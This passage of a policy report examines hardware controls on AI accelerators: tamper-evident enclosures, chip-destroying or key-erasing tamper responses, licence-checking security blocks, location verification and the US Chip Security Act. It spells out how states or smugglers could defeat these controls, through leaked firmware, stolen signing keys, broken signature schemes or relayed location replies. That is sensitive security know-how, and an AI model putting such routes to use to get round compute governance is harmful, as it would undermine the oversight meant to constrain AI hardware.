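| One chip | Manufacturers can add it early, and attackers need very advanced tools | Data has to be encrypted whenever it leaves the chip |
| One accelerator board | It can also protect memory and a separate guarantee processor | The enclosure has to fit each board design |
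| A server tray or rack | It can follow standard dimensions, so it is faster to deploy | One failed part may require opening it, and one successful attack exposes many accelerators |

A large enclosure also gives an attacker more surface to search for a weak point. In the earlier cost formula, putting 72 accelerators behind one wall spreads the cost of breaching it across all 72, so an attacker who needs $72,000 of labour to open a rack pays $1,000 per accelerator, unless each one also has its own protection. Petrie and Aarne therefore suggest using more than one layer, with a larger enclosure making it harder to bring tools close to a protected chip.

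Accelerator failures make large enclosures harder to run, because it is more secure never to open an enclosure for repairs. The manufacturer could include spare accelerators and switch off the ones that fail, as makers of solid-state drives do with worn-out memory. This suits Nvidia's NVL72 rack, where all 72 GPUs connect through central switches. It suits Google's TPUs less well, because they communicate across a grid and data has to travel around a failed chip.

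### Getting the heat out

Every enclosure has to release heat without leaving an opening for tampering tools. Nvidia's B200 GPU gives off up to 1,200 watts, about as much as a small electric heater. The 72 GPUs in an NVL72 rack could together produce 86 kilowatts, not counting the rack's other components.

The protective layer could go between the chip and its cooler. All the heat then has to cross the layer, which must be very thin and conduct heat very well. The cooler can stay outside, where technicians can replace it.

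The alternative is to put the cooler inside the enclosure too. For an air-cooled server, Petrie and Aarne suggest passing the air through metal-coated foam that leaves no straight path to the inside. Radio sensing could detect changes in the foam's shape. In a liquid-cooled server, the pipes could pass through a similar barrier. Or the liquid could circulate within the enclosure and transfer its heat to a second liquid circuit at the wall, so that no coolant crosses the boundary.

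That last arrangement gives an attacker the fewest openings, but it puts more plumbing inside a box that nobody is supposed to open. If a pipe leaks or gets blocked, the owner could lose every accelerator in the box. Petrie and Aarne present all of these as options and report no tests of them. Staat and colleagues' server had fans, but it was an old model with two ordinary processors and produced a fraction of the heat of an AI server.

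### What happens after a break-in

The right response depends on what the enclosure is protecting. Petrie and Aarne discuss three, which designers could combine.

| Response | What it achieves | What the owner still has |
|---|---|---|
| Erase keys and data | Protects a stored model and prevents false signed claims | Possibly a working accelerator |
| Stop sending an "all OK" signal | Warns others not to trust the device again | A working accelerator, until somebody acts |
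| Permanently disable the accelerator | Prevents use that breaks the rules | Scrap |

An owner could block an alarm message by unplugging a cable. But that would also stop an "all OK" signal, so the absence of that signal serves as the warning, as with Sandia's motion detector. If the signal is signed, erasing the signing key upon tampering also prevents the owner from faking it.

Permanently disabling the chip does not require anyone to notice the tampering. Petrie and Aarne list three ways to do it: a damaging voltage surge, many irreversible switches inside the chip, and a material that destroys the chip with heat. They think a voltage surge mechanism could be added to existing accelerators. They think the switches would be highly effective, but the chip's designers would have to build them in from the start. They describe the heat-producing material as more experimental.

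For early versions, Petrie and colleagues suggest a makeshift response in which locks, seals, cameras and simple sensors protect the server, and an alarm makes it wipe its memory and, optionally, the code it needs to start. This would be much quicker to introduce than a new chip. It would also be easier to reverse, since the hardware would be undamaged and an owner who obtained a copy of the code might be able to restore it.

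### One leak frees every chip

Ideally, erasing a key would disable an accelerator without physically damaging it. The manufacturer could encrypt the accelerator's firmware with a key from the enclosure's PUF. Breaking the enclosure would destroy the key, so the accelerator could no longer read its firmware. The enclosure might not need a battery.

Petrie and Aarne object that every accelerator of the same model runs essentially the same firmware, even if the manufacturer encrypts it with many different keys. A state that obtained one readable copy could use it for all its accelerators of that model, and a single disloyal employee of the manufacturer could supply that copy. The attacker would still have to open each enclosure, but it would no longer matter if doing so destroyed the key.

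Giving each accelerator unique data that it would lose if tampered with only partly solves the problem. Designers could encrypt the finely tuned settings that each chip needs to run properly, which differ from chip to chip. But if the manufacturer's procedure for finding those settings leaked, an attacker could work them out again.

The objection also applies to the suggestions by O'Gara and colleagues to erase a key the GPU needs to boot or to delete its calibration data. Such measures still deter owners without access to the manufacturer's secrets, probably including most companies. Against a state with a capable intelligence service, they depend on the manufacturer's ability to keep a program secret for years while many of its engineers work on it.

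The objection is weak when the enclosure protects a model's weights, because the weights are the secret and an attacker who already has a copy has no reason to open the enclosure. A PUF is therefore well suited to preventing theft of the weights. To enforce a rule against a state, the enclosure would need to damage the accelerator itself, which again requires active sensing and a battery. Without a battery, a PUF can detect a break-in only at the next startup, and by then the attacker may have disconnected the mechanism meant to do the damage.

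### What the designers expect against states

Petrie and colleagues want finished flexHEG devices to resist "even highly-motivated nation states". In the technical report, Petrie and Aarne judge that states can probably defeat the best enclosures available today, and that the cost of defeating each additional device is hard to estimate.

That unknown cost is the *m* of the earlier formula, which largely decides whether a state with many accelerators would gain by opening them.

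Petrie and Aarne, like Ansari, do not think the protection has to be perfect. They would support it with inspections, intelligence agencies and rewards for whistleblowers, though these help little against a government that openly abandons an agreement and puts thousands of engineers to work on its accelerators.

A state could also weaken the enclosure before anyone builds it, if it takes part in the design. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider this harder to rule out for an enclosure than for software or the logic of a processor. Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a program does what its specification requires. They have no comparable way to prove that a wall has no weak spot. Aarne and Petrie discuss three ways for rival groups of countries to deal with this:

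- They could design the enclosure together and make each side justify every choice.
- Each side could build its own enclosure, with one inside the other, so that an attacker would have to defeat both.
- Each side could build the enclosures for the other side's accelerators, which gives both a reason to make them strong.

Nesting would add to the cost, though Aarne and Petrie think a rise in overhead from 5% to 10% would be bearable. It would also make cooling even harder, because the heat would have to cross two barriers.

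Swapping enclosures has a different drawback if they can disable the chips inside. Petrie and Aarne warn elsewhere that a state might hide a timer or secret signal in the hardware to sabotage a rival's accelerators. They would deal with many backdoors by keeping the country that designed the enclosure away from the chips. This works against backdoors that someone has to exploit in person, but it would not stop a timer. A government would have to inspect its rival's enclosures very thoroughly before putting its most valuable computers in them, and it might learn from the inspection how to open the enclosures.

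### Prototypes by late 2026

Public demonstrations so far cover separate parts of the design. Petrie and Aarne mention a flexHEG prototype for rule-checking that measures an accelerator's power use in fine detail. These measurements can help identify the type of work an accelerator is doing and are hard to falsify without altering the hardware. They do not show whether an enclosure would keep an attacker out.

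*Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025), the abstract of a talk at the security conference BSides Las Vegas, describes a demonstration of physically destroying a GPU. The speaker argues that destruction gives a stronger guarantee than erasing keys, and that existing industrial components would be cheaper and simpler than custom-made ones. Two philanthropic organisations, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Good Forever Foundation, supported the work.

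The demonstration shows that a small device can destroy a GPU. Connecting the device to a tamper detector was still future work, and that is the harder part. The detector has to be right nearly every time, because a false alarm would destroy the GPU, which is much worse than erasing a key. Data centre operators, insurers and shipping companies would also have to accept explosives inside computer equipment, and technicians would have to work next to them.

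TamperSec, a company that develops enclosures for AI hardware, says in a recruitment notice that its product prevents changes to AI chips even at the nanometre scale. It says this would stop attackers from stealing model weights or disabling governance mechanisms on the chip. The company was seeking engineers to design sensor layers and build prototypes. The notice gives no test results, so the claim is best read as the company's aim.

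An entry in PL Network's directory describes a team designing open, tamper-proof computing hardware that would check its own use against a policy and disable itself after a violation. The team says it has raised philanthropic seed funding and shown prototypes at the AI Security Forum and other events. The entry does not describe the prototypes' capabilities or any attempts to break them. In April 2026, Cankaya and colleagues still listed tamper-proof enclosures for accelerators among the proposed solutions.

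The closest finished product remains Private Machines' low-power server, the ENFORCER.

### How long development would take

Petrie and Aarne propose that an outside organisation spend $10 million to $100 million on a first version that works with leading accelerators. They divide the research into four projects, which could partly run in parallel:

| Project | Estimated work |
|---|---|
| Tamper-evident enclosure | 2 to 10 person-years |
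| Guarantee processor | 2 to 4 person-years to study existing chips, and 10 to 40 to design a new one |
| Reliable record of what the accelerators did | About 24 person-years |
| Automatic checks of that record against the rules | 4 person-years for basic rules, 10 or more for complex ones |

This version of the enclosure would not react to tampering, which is the only reason it looks like the easy part. It would use existing seals, locks and cameras to leave evidence for inspectors, and Petrie and Aarne think it could be ready to deploy in one to three years. They give no estimate for an enclosure that could stop a state from openly breaking an agreement. They would make that a separate project if a promising approach emerged, and they suggest that governments with access to classified research are better placed to judge whether it is feasible.

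If the parts fit easily into existing data centres, Petrie and Aarne expect that deployment could happen within two to four years, which means between 2027 and 2029 counting from their April 2025 report. They had hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies planned to build before 2030. If the parts are hard to retrofit, deployment would have to wait until chipmakers build the protection into new accelerators.

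## Licence-checking circuits built into the chip

An enclosure has to recognise an attack and react before the attacker can stop the reaction. James Petrie, first author of the main flexHEG report, has also proposed a lock that needs neither sensors nor a destructive reaction. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, published in September 2025, describes an accelerator with thousands of small circuits, called *security blocks*, scattered among the parts that do the computing. Each block controls logic that the chip cannot work without, and enables that logic only while the block has a valid licence.

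The idea began as a firmware check. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, estimated that existing AI chips could support such a check within a year if they verified their firmware, refused old versions and had secure memory that survives a loss of power. Manufacturers might welcome the check because it could let them sell chips that export rules would otherwise prohibit. But firmware checks the licence in only one place, so a physical attack there could unlock the whole chip. The security blocks are meant to remove this weakness.

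### One licence from request to expiry

A licence goes through the following steps:

1. When the chip is switched on, every block has an allowance of zero and its logic does not work. Each block generates a random 128-bit number.
2. A small controller on the chip collects the numbers, and the owner sends them to the authority that grants licences.
3. If the authority approves, it signs each number with its private key. Each signature is a licence for one block.
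4. The controller passes the licences back. Each block checks its own against the authority's public key, which the manufacturer has built into the block's wiring.
5. If the signature is valid, the block adds a fixed amount to its allowance and enables its logic.
6. Every operation subtracts one from the allowance. If it reaches zero before another licence arrives, the logic stops.

The logic can be very simple. One of Petrie's examples is a switch that sends data left or right depending on the first digit of its address. If the switch stops working, data no longer reaches the correct part of the chip.

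The random number keeps the owner from using a licence twice. A million chips with 10,000 blocks each, renewing twice a day for five years, would use about 36.5 trillion licences. The chance that a new number matches any earlier one is

36.5 × 10<sup>12</sup> / 2<sup>128</sup> ≈ 10<sup>−25</sup>.

The blocks hold only a public key, so an attacker who reads every circuit on the chip learns nothing that helps forge a licence. The attacker could instead try to alter the key or the check. To make this hard, Petrie repeats both thousands of times and places the checking transistors right beside the logic they control, so any alteration risks breaking the chip.

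Because the allowance measures work rather than time, the blocks do not need a clock that an owner could slow down. The allowance also disappears when the power goes off, and a smuggler has to unplug an accelerator to move it, so the accelerator will arrive with no allowance.

### The size of the blocks

Most of a block is the circuit that checks signatures. Petrie uses a common method based on elliptic curves, called ECDSA, for which engineers have built circuits with fewer than 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, that is about 36,000 transistors. The random-number generator needs fewer than 100 gates, and the rest of the block is also small, so Petrie budgets 40,000 transistors in total. For a chip with 10,000 blocks, the sum is

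10,000 × 40,000 = 400 million transistors,

or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an Nvidia H100.

Ansari considers 40,000 transistors a tight budget. Makers of smartcards and payment terminals have found that protection against side-channel attacks and fault injection takes up space, power and design effort, which the estimate leaves out. The objection is only partly convincing, because side-channel protection hides secrets and the main type of block has none. The block would still need protection against fault injection, but even making it four times as large would bring the total to only 2% of an H100.

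Fitting the licence-checking circuits into a chip's design may be a bigger obstacle than the space they take up. Petrie accepts that adding thousands of them could complicate the chip's physical layout, and that a flaw in them could block legitimate use. Leading chipmakers would have to do much of the design work themselves.

### Stopping without detecting an attack

Engineers call this kind of mechanism a *dead man's switch* because the machine stops unless someone keeps telling it to continue. It is not tamper response, since the chip does not have to sense anything. Unlike a remote "off" command, it works even on a chip that its owner has disconnected from the internet.

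The two approaches also fail in different ways:

| | Enclosure that destroys the chip | Security blocks |
|---|---|---|
| What stops the chip | Sensors detect a break-in | The allowance runs out |
| Power needed while unplugged | A battery for the sensors | None |
| How an honest owner loses use | A false trigger | A late or missing licence |
| How the owner gets it back | Buys a new chip | Obtains a new licence |
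| Effect of losing contact with the authority | None | The chip stops once it has used its allowance |

A false trigger would usually destroy one accelerator or one rack. A failure at the licensing authority could stop every chip that depends on it within days, but they would all work again once new licences arrived. Petrie suggests making each licence last for days, to allow time to restore contact, and planning for satellite links or couriers carrying storage devices.

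Long licences do not help after a power cut, because the chips restart with no allowance. If a storm cut off a data centre's electricity and network together, the chips would stay idle after the power returned until someone delivered new licences. They would stay idle permanently if the authority lost every copy of its private key, so Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several countries or regions. The authority could also withhold licences on purpose, so some buyers fear that such a lock would be a foreign kill switch.

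As an optional, mild form of tamper response, a block could contain a detector for the brief disturbances used in fault injection and reset its allowance to zero when it detects one. After a false trigger, the owner would need a new licence instead of a new chip.

In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026) object that shutting down a whole chip also stops harmless work, and they propose slowing it instead. In simulations of an Nvidia A100 GPU, they restricted the fast memory inside the chip. Cutting some of these memory resources to an eighth of normal reduced performance on AI workloads by up to 80%, and the chip settled at its new speed in well under a millisecond.

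Slowing the chip would be a gentler penalty for an honest owner whose licence is late, but it would leave a dishonest owner with a lot of computing power. At a fifth of their normal speed, 20,000 accelerators still do the work of 4,000. Ansari describes a RAND scheme in which an unlicensed GPU would drop to 1% of its performance, so the same 20,000 would do the work of 200. Ma and colleagues also assume that nobody can alter the chip's circuits, while Petrie's design is largely an attempt to make such alterations impractical.

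### Getting past thousands of locks

Petrie's main goal is to stop a secret private project with $1 billion from unlocking 10,000 or more chips. Such a project could spend $100,000 on each chip, more than an accelerator normally costs. Resisting a state that attacks its chips openly is a more ambitious goal.

Repetition is the main defence. Suppose that an attacker can disable a block successfully 99.9% of the time and otherwise ruins the chip. The chance of disabling all 10,000 is

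0.999<sup>10,000</sup> ≈ 1 in 22,000.

The newest chips also have features smaller than most common circuit-editing machines can resolve. Fault injection would have to work on thousands of separate circuits, and these could vary their timing at random so that a single disturbance does not hit them all at the same point in their operation.

The calculation is too favourable to the defender because it assumes that a single mistake ruins the chip. Accelerators can run with some sections switched off, so an owner might be satisfied with a partly unlocked chip.

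Repetition also does nothing against a weakness that all the blocks share. Petrie acknowledges several:

- Programmers might find a way to do useful work with parts of the chip that no block controls. Auditors would have to check the layout for such gaps.
- Someone involved in design or manufacture might add a backdoor. Petrie would have inspectors take apart a random sample of chips and compare them with the approved design.
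- A thief might steal the authority's private key and issue unlimited licences. Requiring several parties to sign would make this harder, and using different keys for different batches would limit the damage.

All three could be class breaks. The blocks raise *m*, the cost of altering each additional chip in the earlier formula, but a stolen signing key reduces *m* to almost zero.

The blocks could also worry honest owners, because the random numbers have to leave the data centre. Petrie notes that this may raise fears of leaks, especially at sites with no outside connection. Petrie puts the output at about 10 kilobytes, but 10,000 blocks sending 16 bytes each would produce 160 kilobytes per chip at every renewal. An owner cannot tell a random number from encrypted data by looking at it, which is a version of the problem that Simmons found in treaty monitoring.

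Ansari compares the blocks with a flexHEG enclosure. The blocks provide redundancy, but they are spread across the chip with no protective wall around them. An enclosure lets designers concentrate their defences on one boundary, which is easier to strengthen, but the guarantee processor inside is a single point of failure and might slow the accelerator down. Ansari favours enclosures for international verification and, for domestic rules in the near term, adapting the performance counters that GPUs already have.

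Designers can also put a chip with security blocks inside an enclosure, which Petrie lists among the extra defences for such a chip. An attacker who opened the enclosure would still have a locked chip. The blocks also avoid the problem of leaked firmware, because their design can be public and the only secret that matters, the signing key, is never on the chip.

In April 2026 Ansari classed hardware off-switches as technically plausible but lacking working prototypes. Work has continued since the original proposal. Ma and colleagues cite a "Security Block Architecture" that Petrie and Peter Drotos posted online in 2026.

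### Cryptography that nobody can replace

Building the public key and the signature check into the wiring prevents anyone from changing them, including the chip's owner and the licensing authority. The authority therefore cannot make existing chips trust a new key if someone steals the signing key, or repair the check if someone finds a way to forge signatures.

This concern became more pressing in December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms. They said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's *post-quantum* standards, newer methods designed to withstand future quantum computers.

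Three days earlier, the National Security Agency had urged operators of sensitive US systems to move to post-quantum methods faster. The NSA (2026) singled out hardware roots of trust and firmware signatures because they may be impossible to update after purchase, which could force owners to replace the hardware. New purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026).

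The announcement does not show that anyone can forge a licence for Petrie's blocks. The weaknesses may concern a different algorithm or be too slight to exploit in practice. The announcement also offers no reassurance about ECDSA, because ECDSA is not one of the post-quantum standards. A large enough quantum computer could break ECDSA in any case, as Petrie acknowledges.

If forging licences became easy, all 10,000 blocks on every chip would accept the forgeries, and the owner would not have to open any hardware. A state that discovered how to do this could keep it secret, and the authority would see only that it was no longer receiving renewal requests from some chips.

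The problem is less severe for licences than for secret messages, because an adversary can record an encrypted message today and decrypt it years later, whereas a forged licence is useful only while the chip is still worth running. Still, a signature method that designers choose in 2027, for a chip that goes on sale in 2029, might have to remain secure until the mid-2030s.

Switching to a post-quantum signature would help, but the new scheme could also turn out to be weak. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an AI-discovered attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The attack affected no production systems, but a chip with HAWK built into its wiring could not have switched to another scheme.

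NIST's own standards look much safer. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, examined a new quantum attack on the type of mathematics behind ML-DSA, one of NIST's post-quantum signature standards. The attack would need far more than 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations against the smallest version. But the group expects the attack to improve. It recommends combining schemes based on different mathematics and designing systems so that operators can replace each scheme quickly.

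Security blocks can follow the first recommendation but not the second. Petrie proposes putting several types of block on each chip:

| Type of block | What would let an attacker forge its licences |
|---|---|
| Elliptic-curve signature | A mathematical break, a large quantum computer or a stolen signing key |
| Post-quantum signature | A mathematical break or a stolen signing key |
| Secret key shared with the authority, using the AES-256 cipher | A break of the cipher, or theft of the secret keys |
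| List of secret random bits shared with the authority | Theft of the list, or enough guesses |

If each type made up a quarter of the 10,000 blocks, someone who could forge one kind of licence would still have 7,500 blocks to get past. The 40,000-transistor estimate applies only to the elliptic-curve type, so a chip that mixes types would need a new estimate.

The last type uses no cryptography. The manufacturer stores 10,000 random bits in the block and gives the authority a copy. Each licence must supply 50 of these bits, which the block selects at random. After 100 licences, an eavesdropper would have seen at most 5,000 bits, or half the list. Forging the next licence would mean guessing about 25 unknown bits, which takes roughly 2<sup>25</sup> attempts, or about a year if the block allows one attempt per second.

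Mathematical discoveries cannot weaken this last type, but it again puts secrets on the chip, which an owner could try to read out. If every block has different secrets, reading one block's secrets does not unlock the others. The authority would also have to guard a list for every such block on every chip. Each licence uses up part of the list, so Petrie would renew these blocks' licences monthly instead of daily, and they would take longer to stop a chip whose owner had broken the rules.

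## The Chip Security Act, Nvidia's location checks and China's objections

The Chip Security Act, a US bill, is the proposed rule closest to becoming law. It would require a way to check whether AI accelerators sold abroad have ended up in China or another forbidden country, which is much milder than requiring chips to stop working without a licence. In early December 2026, congressional leaders were preparing to add it to the annual defence bill. The act would order the government to study ways of preventing tampering, but it would not require tamper response.

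### From a tracking requirement to an assessment

Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 15 May 2025 with six colleagues from both parties. According to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, Senator Tom Cotton leads the Senate version.

The first version of the U.S. House's *Chip Security Act* (2025) gave the Department of Commerce 180 days to require location verification on every advanced AI chip before export. Exporters would have to report credible information that a chip had moved or changed hands, or that someone had tried to tamper with it. Within a year, Commerce would also study further measures, including ways to prevent tampering, verify a chip's workload, and change how illegally acquired chips function. The last of these could include slowing down a smuggled chip or switching it off.

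The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten version 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to the legislative tracker wtfvote.us (*Chip Security Act*). In June, Huizenga offered another version, which starts with an assessment, as an amendment to the defence bill (U.S. House, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

| | Original bill, May 2025 | Amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
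| First step | Require location verification within 180 days | Assess the options and report to Congress within 210 days |
| First requirement for exported chips | Location verification on every chip | Within a year, some reliable way to tell whether a chip has been diverted |
| First study of anti-tamper methods | Within one year | Within two years |
| What follows the study | Commerce must require the methods it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them |
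| Changing how smuggled chips function | On the list to study | Not on the list |

Under the amendment, Commerce could accept signals from the chip, regular audits of the buyer's site, or statements from a trusted company that all its chips are accounted for. The amendment does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, any other mechanism that may hinder how a chip works, or a location check that needs physical changes to the hardware. It does not forbid Commerce from requiring them either. The wording is more compatible with some tamper responses than with others, since erasing a key that the chip uses only to sign statements would not hinder its computing, but blowing its fuses would.

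Both versions require Commerce to estimate the cost of tampering with chips at scale. Petrie and Aarne found that cost hard to estimate for enclosures. Even a rough official estimate in a classified annex might be the Act's most useful contribution to the debate over tamper response.

### Where the bill stands in December 2026

Huizenga drafted an amendment in 2025 to attach the Act to a defence bill (U.S. House, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, 2025), but it did not become law. The second attempt has gone much further. In July 2026 *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), an article on Senator Jim Banks's website, reported that the Senate's defence bill would include the Act along with the AI Overwatch Act, which would restrict chip sales to China, and the MATCH Act, which covers the machines that make chips.

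In November, House Speaker Mike Johnson said a consensus was growing in Congress for limits on chip exports, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott backed the measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which cites Politico. Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that Scott's was the last approval the leaders needed, and that they expected to release the defence package within days.

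As of 5 December the Act is not law. Both chambers have to pass the final package and the president has to sign it, and the final wording may differ from the June amendment. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the odds look good. If this one fails or leaves out the Act, the Act will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it and repeat the committee stage.

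If the June wording became law on 31 December 2026, Commerce would have to send Congress its first report by late July 2027 and issue a final rule by the end of that year. The first anti-tamper study would be due by the end of 2028, and Commerce could take until the end of 2030 to impose any requirements based on it. By then, many of the accelerators sold in 2026 would be close to retirement.

### How timed signals locate a chip

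Satellite navigation works badly for this purpose because its signals are too weak to get through data centre walls and are easy to fake. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the method that supporters of the bill usually have in mind, which measures how quickly the chip answers a message:

1. A *landmark server*, a trusted computer in a known place, sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a timer.
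2. The chip signs the number with its private identity key and returns the signature.
3. The server stops the timer and checks the signature against the public key on record for that chip.
4. The server works out the greatest distance from which a reply could have arrived in that time.

If *t* is the time between sending the number and receiving the reply, and *c* is the speed of light, the distance to the chip is at most

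*d* = *ct* / 2.

Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, so a chip whose reply reaches a server within 10 milliseconds of the request must be within 1,500 km of it, because the signal has to travel both ways. A chip that answers a server in Kuala Lumpur that quickly cannot be on China's Hainan island, which is more than 1,800 km away. The true distance is usually much shorter than the limit, because signals in cables travel more slowly than light in a vacuum and the chip needs time to sign its reply.

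The owner can make the chip look farther away by delaying its reply, but cannot make the reply arrive sooner. A quick reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is nearby, while a slow one is ambiguous because a congested network might have caused the delay.

These location checks depend on a key that nobody can extract from the chip. A smuggler could leave a small computer in Malaysia to forward the server's messages to a chip in China, but the round trip would make the answers late. With a copy of the chip's key, the computer could sign the answers itself and avoid the delay. One cheap machine might then stand in for thousands of smuggled accelerators. The real chips in China would not respond to the server, so the same identity would not appear in two places, which is the warning sign that helps catch copied pay-television cards.

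Tamper response would help here. Erasing the key would be enough, because the smuggler could not fake the chip's location without it. Someone would notice the missing replies, and under the June amendment Commerce could require companies to report them after a reasonable time for repairs. Without tamper response, the check is only as secure as the protection around the built-in key, and the makers of today's accelerators do not promise that their chips will withstand physical attacks. The check should still catch the typical smuggler, who relabels boxes and lacks the laboratory needed to attack a chip.

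The system would need 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, according to estimates from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, cited by Transformer. The total would be $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, less than the price of a thousand accelerators. The firmware update might cost under $1 million, and IAPS thought deployment could take as little as six months. Researchers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100, using servers rented from Google.

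### What Fleet Intelligence can enforce

In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their GPUs across several data centres. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the software could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not elaborate on whether it could prevent smuggling.

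The software was mostly optional for its first year. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "non-US Neocloud providers", meaning foreign companies whose main business is renting out GPUs, to use the software. It lets them verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls. Nvidia said the tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and that its staff would continue to check customers' sites in person.

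TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers* links the decision to US rules that took effect on 19 November. The rules require exporters to get a licence before shipping advanced accelerators to any data centre that supplies large amounts of computing to companies in countries barred from buying the chips. Location checks only partly help to enforce this, because they can show that a GPU has stayed in Malaysia but not whether a Chinese company is using it over the internet.

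The software would have hindered the smuggler in CNAS's example, who moved 2,400 chips from Malaysia to China. The chips' reports would have stopped or changed once they left their data centre, and Nvidia or BIS could have asked questions within days. Nvidia can also refuse to sell more chips to a company whose GPUs disappear, which is a serious threat to a business that needs each new generation.

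That threat does little to deter a shell company that plans to buy once and disappear. Nvidia describes Fleet Intelligence as a tool for verifying chips and doesn't suggest that it can disable them, so a GPU that stops reporting keeps computing. The new requirement also covers only one group of customers. Chipmakers sell millions of accelerators a year, so 100,000 GPUs is a small share of those in use.

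Fleet Intelligence is therefore much more like a seal than a lock. It may reveal that a chip is missing sooner than an annual visit would, but someone would still have to find it.

### Smuggling and the industry's objections

Supporters of the Act have strong evidence that chip smuggling is a problem. Transformer cites a *Financial Times* investigation which found that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. Erich Grunewald of IAPS told Transformer that shipments range from a handful of GPUs to 10,000, and usually go through a distributor or shell company in a third country. *Moolenaar* (November 2025), from the House Select Committee on China, cited a new indictment over chips sent through Thailand and Malaysia as a reason to pass the bill. *Tracking AI Chips*, a 2026 report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, also describes the smuggling as large-scale.

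Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". But according to Faisal, Huang acknowledged at a Senate hearing in December 2026 that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China.

The industry's main objection is that the technology is not ready. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, and other trade groups asked the House to review the technology's feasibility before passing a law. In March 2026 the association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster, however, told *MIT Technology Review* that when the safeguards came up in private, Nvidia's representatives reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this." He said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked about it.

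The H100 demonstration and Nvidia's software make it hard to call basic location checks "infeasible". The association has a stronger case on robustness, because a demonstration with a cooperative owner does not show how well the system would work across thousands of data centres, over unreliable networks and against people trying to fool it. CBO (2026), the budget office of Congress, expected the bill's cost to private companies to stay below the threshold that federal law sets for costly mandates. That estimate does not settle what a hardware system would cost, because Commerce could meet the requirement with audits alone.

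Congress has accepted much of the criticism. Besides the opening assessment, the June amendment lets Commerce waive the requirements if foreign chips without them put American companies at too great a disadvantage. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a blogger who admits to having no legal background, complains that the bill is too slow and too easy to satisfy. Rehman notes that the March version allows "periodic" audits without requiring them to be random or at short notice, so an owner could prepare for the visit. The June amendment has the same wording. The CNAS case shows that the objection is sound, since the smuggler needed the chips in place only long enough to satisfy the inspectors.

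### Backdoors and kill switches

China objects that the hardware might do more than check a chip's location. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain suspected backdoors in the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. The regulator cited calls by US lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips, but published no technical evidence of a backdoor. When the three chip bills moved towards inclusion in the defence bill a year later, Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

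Nvidia told the regulator within days that its GPUs have no backdoors or kill switches and should not have them, because hackers and hostile governments could exploit them. It cited the Clipper chip, an American encryption chip from 1993 with built-in government access, in which a researcher soon found a serious flaw.

Transformer replies that location checks need neither a backdoor nor a kill switch, and that the Act requires neither. That is correct, and it weakens Nvidia's argument against this particular bill. A hacker can do far less with a chip that signs a random number than with one that obeys a remote shutdown command. The security argument is much stronger against a tamper response or licence check that can disable thousands of accelerators. Both versions of the bill require Commerce to examine whether further mechanisms would introduce new vulnerabilities.

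A foreign buyer has reason to worry even if Nvidia's statement is true. Nvidia signs the firmware that its GPUs accept, and Petrie estimated in 2024 that an update could make existing chips require a licence to run. A chip that has no kill switch today could therefore get one later. The buyer could refuse the update, but would then miss security fixes and might lose support for new software. Because this risk comes from the manufacturer's control of firmware, it would remain even if Congress dropped the Chip Security Act.

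The US government appears to have a similar concern about its own equipment. The June 2026 National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) reportedly bars outsiders from disabling national security systems that are already deployed. If that covers the AI chips inside those systems, the government could not easily accept chips that stop working when an outside authority withholds a licence. The Chip Security Act would not create this conflict, because the June amendment exempts chips in the United States. Other governments could reasonably ask for the same protection for their own military computers.

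### Who holds the keys

How much a buyer has to trust someone else depends on the mechanism:

| Mechanism | Who controls the important key | Who could stop the chip | What the buyer would want to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timed location check | The chip holds it, and the manufacturer keeps the matching public key on record | Nobody, unless the firmware also contains a shutdown | That the firmware does nothing else |
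| Expiring licence | The authority that signs licences | The authority, by refusing to renew | Who can use the signing key, and under what rules |
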